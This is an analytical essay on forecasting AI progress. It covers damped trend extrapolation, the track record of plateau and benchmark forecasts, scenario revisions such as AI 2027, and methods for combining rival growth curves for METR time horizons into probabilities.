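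Their forecast for solar panel prices is an example of a trend forecast with realistic uncertainty. Prices had fallen about 10% a year, so the central forecast was a drop of more than 80% between 2013 and 2030. They still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond found that progress up to 11 years ahead was not significantly faster or slower than extrapolation predicted. Further ahead, it was slightly slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. They had begun with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which ones to remove, so the results probably overstate how accurate extrapolation is.

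Other forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which forecasts based on expert judgment, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate cost reductions.

### Damped trends

Forecasters don't have to choose between a straight line and a fixed ceiling. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a method that lets a trend fade. If S is the current level and T is the current growth per period, the forecast n periods ahead is

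S + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)·T

The constant φ is usually between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged, and at φ = 0 the forecast stays at S. In between, growth shrinks by the same proportion each period, and the forecast approaches a limit of S + T·φ/(1 − φ). With S = 100, T = 10 and φ = 0.9, that limit is 190. The forecast is 137 after five periods and 159 after ten, compared with 150 and 200 for a straight line.

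Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series, mostly of sales and economic data, holding back the last 6 to 18 observations of each.

| Periods ahead | Average error, damped trend | Average error, straight trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |

The improvement came mainly from noisy monthly and quarterly data. In a subset of 111 series examined more closely, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of those and did no better on average than a straight line. A rival system damped every trend, and its forecasts for strongly trending series were well below the actual values.

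Twenty years later, forecasters still found the damped trend method hard to beat. *Why the damped trend works*, which uses series from the later M3 forecasting competition, suggests this is because fitting the damping parameter φ automatically selects among simpler methods, from a random walk to a fixed trend. The record therefore supports estimating the amount of damping from the data, but gives little support to assuming a slowdown in a series that shows none.

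For AI, S could be the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The table starts from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Growth starts at 2.8 doublings a year (one every 131 days), and this rate is multiplied by φ each year. The values of φ are illustrative.

| φ | One-month horizon (167 working hours) | Eventual ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | June 2027 | None |
| 0.9 | September 2027 | About 200,000 working years |
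| 0.7 | August 2028 | About 1,100 hours |
| 0.5 | Never | About 80 hours |

Mild damping delays the forecast date of a one-month horizon by less than three months, and the ceiling it implies is too high to affect the forecast. The growth rate would have to fall by nearly half every year for the horizon to level off below one month. Growth in METR's series has sped up since 2024, so a fitted damping parameter φ would probably be close to 1, where 1 means no damping.

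### Plateaus forecast too early

The best-known argument against predicting a plateau is that past forecasters have predicted one too soon. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives two examples from outside AI, along with the failed forecast that METR's time horizon would not exceed five hours.

- In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the fall would slow, and it continued at about the same pace.
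- Successive energy outlooks projected that annual additions of solar power would level off, and they kept growing.

Both examples show that a forecaster can be right that a trend must end and still be wrong about when, many times in a row. They are much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Alexander picked forecasts that had failed, presenting them as a "hall of fame" of mistakes. The birth-rate example also covers only countries where rates kept falling, so it omits any where the projected slowdown arrived on time. Alexander notes that South Korea's rate may recently have stopped falling.

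The repeated failures aren't independent either. An agency that uses a similar method every year makes much the same mistake every year, so many wrong projections may reflect a single error. The solar projections come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, whose main scenarios assume the policies that governments have adopted or announced. Part of their error therefore came from leaving out new policies. Even if a curve fitted to past installations had given the right forecast, it would not have accounted for those policies.

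It is easy to list opposite examples, starting with the airspeed record, which did level off. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, and that coal costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890.

Forecasters were also too hopeful about some newer energy technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions made in 2022 with the results for 2024. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while superforecasters predicted 320,000 and experts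 predicted 600,000.

To measure how often plateau forecasts fail, someone would have to collect them when they were made, before the outcomes were known. Neither list was compiled that way. The pooled technology studies come closer, and they show that trends usually persist for about a decade, with errors in both directions.

### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

In the same tournament, forecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress. They gave the following probabilities to results that AI systems later achieved.

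| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a log score of −3.8 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has −2.5. A forecast of 50% would have scored −0.7. Across the 38 questions settled so far, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. But many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules.

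People who already expected rapid progress did better in a 2025 survey, although they were forecasting only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

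| Measure at the end of 2025 | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
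| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters' benchmark predictions were close twice, too low twice and too high once. Flawed problems may largely explain the overestimate. The OpenAI audit mentioned earlier found serious flaws in 82 of that benchmark's 500 problems, although Epoch AI doubted that bad questions had held scores down. If the tests for most of those 82 problems rejected correct answers, honest solutions could not have reached 88%. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many participants assumed would have produced at most $19 billion.

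More recent expert forecasts have again been low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and others each month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. However, the hard part had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast may have been much less wrong than the score suggests.

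In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview at METR's longer-run doubling times gives eight hours around the end of 2026, so this question should soon provide a clear test of extrapolation against expert judgment.

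Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. An Effective Altruism Forum post points out that one question asks what share of panellists will choose each of several scenarios in 2030, but that the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of panellists will pick the slow scenario answers "30%", and so does someone who is only 51% sure. Neither the Brier score nor the log score can grade that answer as a probability.

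### Scenarios and revised predictions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress through 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months takes about 18.

The grade has at least two weaknesses: the AI Futures Project marked its own work, and some items are hard to measure. The scenario's starting estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 was too high. The project later thought the speed-up had reached that level only by the end of the year. Measured from the original estimate, progress looks close to zero, although AI's contribution had grown. By contrast, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a comment from the graders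 on the blog Second Thoughts.

Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted but still fast, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given late 2029 as his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved that median to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

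Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revised a forecast even faster. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 came out, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours.

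Cotra's revision relies on METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6, but she also had the model's results on METR's 19 longest software tasks, 14 of which it solved at least once. The time horizon would have to double about every 107 days to get from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December, which is close to the recent pace. METR's old tasks can't measure a horizon that long, so neither forecast can be scored on them. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.01 and the score of someone who said 1% will be 0.0001, so that single outcome would barely distinguish the two forecasters.

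Forecasters have revised their expectations of AI progress in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later post on the same blog, reports that several successive models beat expectations, including some released after an earlier upward revision. Forecasters who revise this much after each new model may be overreacting to random variation.

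Vaguer predictions are harder to grade. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) examines eight claims from a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four as open or too early to judge. The "on track" ratings are one reader's judgment, and a scoring rule can't be applied to the claims because they don't include probabilities. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also imprecise, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a precise definition before putting the chance at about 6%.

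### Moving dates for AGI

No forecast of AGI has been settled in a way everyone accepts, so the only record is how the predicted dates have moved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates shifted from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. In surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

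These shifts show that many people were surprised, but not that the new dates are right. If forecasters weighed evidence well, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests they had been reacting too slowly to evidence. It could also come from a few large surprises that affected everyone at once, or from forecasters copying one another.

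A good short-term record also doesn't show who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. People with either view can forecast benchmark results accurately, because the two groups disagree partly about what benchmarks measure.

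One tournament question will test AGI forecasts more directly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, superforecasters will get a log score of −4.6 and experts −2.4. Otherwise, both scores will be close to zero.

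## Combining forecasts that disagree about the curve

Past forecasts don't show that any one curve is best, so a forecaster has to combine several. Averaging the dates they predict fails if one model predicts that the event will never happen. Suppose one model predicts that AI will reach some level in 2027, another predicts 2029 and a third predicts never. Leaving out the third gives an average of 2028, but ignores the possibility that AI never reaches that level. Replacing "never" with 2100 gives 2052, and replacing it with 2200 gives 2085, so the average depends on an arbitrary choice of date.

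Averaging probabilities instead of dates makes it possible to include a model that predicts AI will never reach a given level. Each model gives a probability that AI will reach that level by a certain date, and a model that predicts "never" gives zero. If three models give 90%, 40% and 0% for the end of 2028, the average is 43%. Repeating this for later dates gives a complete forecast. The combined probability may level off below 100%, and if it never reaches 50%, the forecast has no median date.

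Averaging dates or levels also hides how far apart the models are. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. The faster trend since 2024, a doubling every 109 days on METR's original tasks, implied more than 60 hours, but she gave only a 20% chance to anything above 40. If she had weighted the two trends equally, her forecast would have been much wider.

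### Methods for setting weights

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | The forecasts alone | Their average | The list contains near-copies or a plainly bad forecast |
| Bates and Granger's weights | Past errors of each forecast | Weights for averaging predicted values | Past errors are few or conditions change |
| Bayesian model averaging | Prior weights and the data | The probability that each model is the true one | No model on the list is true |
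| Stacking | Predictions of held-out data | Weights that give the blend its best score | The held-out data don't resemble the future |
| Linear pooling | Probabilities and weights | The weighted average probability | Forecasters have separate pieces of evidence |
| Logarithmic pooling | Probabilities and weights | A probability from averaged log odds | One forecast is at or near zero |

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic and found that the combination could have smaller squared errors than either set. If the typical errors of two unbiased forecasts are σ₁ and σ₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the first is

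w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If two forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 20 and their errors are uncorrelated, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight, and the combination has a typical error of 8.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the better forecast gets all the weight, and above that, the formula gives the other forecast a negative weight. Correlation matters a great deal for AI forecasts because curves fitted to the same AI models tend to miss in the same direction. The method also works only with numbers, so it could combine predicted time horizons for the end of 2028 but not a set of dates that includes "never".

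Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over all the values its constants could have had, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This averaging can penalize a saturating curve for starting with a wide range of possible ceilings. Suppose the data rule out half of the range a forecaster initially considered. Before rescaling, the curve has half the weight it would have had if she had considered only the surviving half, even though both versions now make the same forecast.

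Stacking chooses the model weights that give the combined forecast the best total log score on data left out of the fit, without determining which model is true. If two models predict the left-out data almost equally well, very different weights give almost the same score.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back to a probability. For equally weighted forecasts of 50% and 1%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 9%. If the lower forecast is 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls only to 25%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 1%. A forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

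Linear pooling is the natural choice for curves that are rival explanations of the same data. It takes the probability of reaching a given level under each curve, weights it by the probability that the curve is right, and adds the results. When forecasters know different things, however, pooling can understate their combined evidence. If two forecasters start at 50% and independent evidence moves each to 80%, the evidence together justifies about 94%, but linear and logarithmic pooling both give 80%.

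### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In *Combining forecasts* (1989), Robert Clemen reviewed about 200 earlier works and found that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate combinations. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) found the same for economic growth and called this result the "forecast combination puzzle". In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights that the more elaborate combinations give each forecast.

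The effect is large when there are few past errors. Suppose two forecasts are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, so the best weights are 50% each. A forecaster who estimates the weights from three past errors per forecast will typically miss by 25 percentage points, and her combination will have an average squared error 25% larger than a simple average would. Error-based weights for AI would be about this unreliable, because there are only about three separate two-year forecasts to learn from.

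Most of this evidence comes from economic and business series, where the competing forecasts usually differ by modest amounts. It is a good reason not to estimate weights from a handful of AI results, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right when one curve predicts a plateau and another predicts accelerating growth.

### Weights for curves that fit equally well

The online reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave its four curves held-out scores within about 6 points of one another. A forecaster who treated that gap as a difference in log probability would consider the best curve about 400 times (e^6) as likely as the worst. Including METR's older models shrinks the gap to about 3 points and the ratio to about 20, so the ratio is too unstable to be a good basis for weighting the curves.

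The weights then have to come from something other than how well each curve fits the data. One source is knowledge about causes, such as how long companies can keep increasing their spending and how much AI speeds up its own development. Another is the record of other technologies, whose trends have usually persisted for about a decade. Neither source gives exact weights, so it is better to show the forecast for a range of weights than for a single set.

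Giving each curve equal weight also favors some claims over others, because the result depends on how the forecaster lists the curves. The reanalysis has one saturating curve, one exponential and two super-exponential curves, so equal weights give half the total to super-exponential growth. Dividing the weight equally between slowing, steady and accelerating growth raises the saturating curve's share from a quarter to a third. Grouping curves by the claim they represent is more sensible than giving a claim extra weight because it has two formulas.

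Forecasters who use a saturating curve also have to specify its ceiling. A ceiling of ten years, for example, would not stop AI from reaching a one-month time horizon. The weight on saturation should therefore be the probability of a ceiling low enough, or a slowdown early enough, to keep AI from reaching the level in question by the forecast date.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a default for people who don't trust any model of AI progress. He argues that they should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He counts seven years of AI scaling, from 2019 to 2026, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within the next two years.

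The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life, so the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted *a* years, it will last at least *s* more only if that share is no greater than a/(a + s). Hence

chance of lasting at least s more years = a / (a + s)

For a = 7 and s = 2 this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for a break.

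The chance falls to 50% after seven more years, so seven years is the median. Alexander also calls it the average, but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a small share of trends last extremely long. The formula is a Pareto distribution. Squaring its right-hand side gives another Pareto distribution that does have an average of seven more years, but its median is only 2.9 years, and the chance of a break within two years is 40%.

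The choice of start date matters even more.

| Trend | Years so far | Chance of a break within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid growth in training compute, since 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| Alexander's scaling era, since 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, since 2024 | 2 | 50% |

None of these can be singled out as the age of "the" AI trend. The rule also ignores known limits. If companies can't keep multiplying their spending beyond 2030, another seven years at the present rate is less likely than the rule implies. Alexander agrees that it is better to understand the process where possible, and says that people who predict a ceiling should either offer a model or explain why they reject the rule. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who predict acceleration. The 22% isn't the probability of saturation, because a break could also be an acceleration.

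### A worked combination

The published crossing dates for the four curves can be turned into probabilities that AI will reach a one-month horizon, probably about 730 hours, at 50% success by the end of 2028.

For the linear curve, the mean date is September 2028 and the upper end of the 95% interval is May 2029, eight months later. In a normal distribution, the upper end lies 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 4.1 months. The end of December is 3.5 months, or 0.86 standard deviations, after mid-September, so the probability of reaching one month by the end of 2028 is 80%. The same steps give the other probabilities in the table. The saturating curve almost never reaches one month, so it gets a probability of zero.

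| Curve | Chance by end of 2028 | Equal weights | Sceptical weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear ability (exponential horizon) | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Quadratic | 99% | 25% | 10% |
| Power law | 97% | 25% | 10% |
| Saturating | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| **Combined probability** | | **69%** | **28%** |

Nearly all of the difference in the combined probability comes from the weight on saturation. Raising that weight from 10% to 70%, with the rest divided equally between the linear and quadratic curves, lowers the probability from 83% to 28%. With the weight on saturation held at 25%, the probability is 60% if the rest goes to the linear curve and 74% if it goes to the quadratic. Equal weights on slowing, steady and accelerating growth give 60%.

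Logarithmic pooling would be a bad choice here because its result depends heavily on probabilities too small to estimate from METR's data. With equal weights, it gives 77% if "almost never" means 1%, 37% if it means 0.001%, and 0% if it means never.

The choice between the growing curves matters more for harder targets. The linear curve gives a 34% chance of reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success by the end of 2028, compared with 96% for the quadratic and 88% for the power law. With equal weights, the combined probability is 55%. These figures are for tasks of average difficulty. For randomly chosen tasks, the combined probability drops to 17%, but METR staff disputed the estimates behind that figure.

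### Updating on one measurement

The reanalysis used data only up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the later result for Claude Opus 4.6 can be used to update the weights. Each curve's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability density it assigned to the result.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Lowering this by 20%, the most that METR's correction took off recent models, gives about 4.3 hours.
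2. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. At the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months, the growing curves predict about 6.4 hours. (They differ little over so short a period.)
3. The reanalysis gives no prediction for the saturating curve, so suppose that growth had slowed by half. The prediction is then about 5.2 hours.
4. METR measured 12 hours, and Cotra gives the lower end of the interval as 5.3 hours. On a logarithmic scale, 6.4 hours is 1.5 standard deviations below the measurement and 5.2 hours is 2.0 below.
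5. A normal distribution makes the first miss about 2.3 times as likely as the second, so the growing curves gain by that factor.

| | Equal weights | Sceptical weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on saturation, before | 25% | 70% |
| Weight on saturation, after | 12% | 50% |
| Chance of a one-month horizon by end of 2028, before | 69% | 28% |
| Chance of a one-month horizon by end of 2028, after | 81% | 46% |

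The two forecasters have moved closer together but still disagree a lot. The size of the update depends on how definite the saturating forecast was. If it had shown the curve already flat at 4.3 hours, the factor would be about 7, and the weight on saturation would fall to 5% for one forecaster and 25% for the other. A saturating curve with a much higher ceiling would have predicted almost the same value as the other curves and lost almost no weight.

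All the curves' predictions were too low, so a full analysis would refit them, which would also make their crossing dates earlier. METR notes that errors in different models' horizons are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. However, a single model can be unusually good for its date, and this calculation doesn't account for that.

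### Forecasting each step separately

Forecasters can also combine information by modeling the causes of progress instead of choosing between curves. They estimate each link between inputs and AGI separately, then run a simulation many times.

1. Draw a path for compute, including the possibility that money runs short or that companies pause.
2. Draw a rate of algorithmic progress that depends on compute for experiments and on how much AI speeds up research.
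3. Convert compute and algorithms into task performance, using a scaling relation that may bend.
4. Draw the level of performance that would count as AGI, allowing for the gap between tests and real work.
5. Record the date when the run reaches that level, or record that it never does.

The share of runs that reach AGI by a date is the forecast probability. Runs that never get there simply stay in the total.

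The draws must preserve the dependence between steps. Suppose compute is equally likely to grow fivefold or twofold a year, and algorithmic efficiency is equally likely to grow threefold or 1.6-fold. If the two are independent, effective compute is equally likely to grow by a factor of 15, 8, 6 or 3.2 a year. If algorithmic progress slows whenever compute growth does, only 15 and 3.2 remain possible.

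| Growth in effective compute over three years | Chance if independent | Chance if linked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 125-fold (5× a year) | 75% | 50% |
| At least 1,000-fold (10× a year) | 25% | 50% |

Each input has the same distribution in both columns. Treating linked inputs as independent would make the middle outcomes look too likely and understate the chances of an early plateau and of very fast progress.

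A simulation can also show how a slowdown in spending or a research breakthrough would affect progress, which a curve fitted to dates can't. But each link in the simulation needs its own estimate, so a detailed model can give a precise answer that depends mostly on the modellers' guesses.

### The AI Futures model

The best-known current model of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group introduced the model in December 2025, it predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant reason was that the new model predicted AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

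The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows super-exponentially as effective compute increases, and their answers lead to vastly different dates. This is the same problem as choosing between the four curves, so the simulation still had to make that choice in one of its links.

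The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the compute needed, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1 using its doubling time. In a made-up example, if uplift is 2 and this quantity doubles every six months, uplift reaches 5 after one year and 17 after two.

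In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates much earlier. Using METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. That put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

All of them now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

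### Criticism of the model and its evidence

The November forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR estimated the total acceleration at 1.3- to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's own contribution could be about 1.2- to 2.4-fold. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation.

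The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but more experiments or staff could still be responsible. If inputs explain most of the acceleration, it will last only as long as companies can keep increasing them so quickly.

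Self-reported productivity gains are hard to translate into overall progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the estimate from a few months earlier. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the employees' estimates were far too high or large gains in individual work had a much smaller effect on research as a whole.

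Naam mainly objects to using benchmarks to infer how well AI does real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also estimates that the horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to give more support to forecasts of rapid progress.

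| Estimated human time for the research task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These findings can be reconciled fairly easily. If we draw METR's type of logistic curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became flatter. This calculation is rough, since it uses only two points per month and a long extrapolation to 80%, but it suggests that the forecast depends heavily on how reliable an AI researcher has to be. Progress looks almost as fast as on METR's benchmark if half of the AI's attempts can fail because they are easy to check, but much slower if people can't easily check the work.

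In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but not its size. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He points out that small changes in how quickly an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

Agreement between models of this type is weaker evidence than it appears, because models with the same structure can share the same mistake. For example, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures model in February 2026 (METR, 2026). A forecaster who gave both models full weight would count much of the same evidence twice. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes as they come in.

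### Observations that would shift the weights

A useful observation is one that the curves predict differently, measured on tasks that the best models don't already pass.

- **Linear ability, or an exponential horizon:** The time horizon keeps doubling every four to five months over several model generations, on the same set of tasks and with steady growth in compute.
- **Quadratic ability:** The number of doublings per year rises by about the same amount each year. Going from three to four and then to five would fit.
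- **Power-law ability:** The number of doublings per year also rises, but by less each year. If it fell instead, the fitted exponent would drop below 1 and the curve would describe slower-than-exponential growth. The reanalysis found no support for that in METR's data.
- **Saturating ability:** Doubling times lengthen for two or more generations while compute and research effort keep growing at their old rates.

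Evidence that AI was speeding up research at several companies, without faster growth in spending, would favour the two accelerating curves. So would shorter intervals between generations of models, if each generation still brought as large an improvement. A single jump between two models would be weak evidence, because it could be a one-off gain.

Sarma and colleagues suggest abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines if AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. If AI meets the software condition, progress could still level off at projects of several months, so a forecaster should then give less weight to low ceilings, but not to all ceilings.
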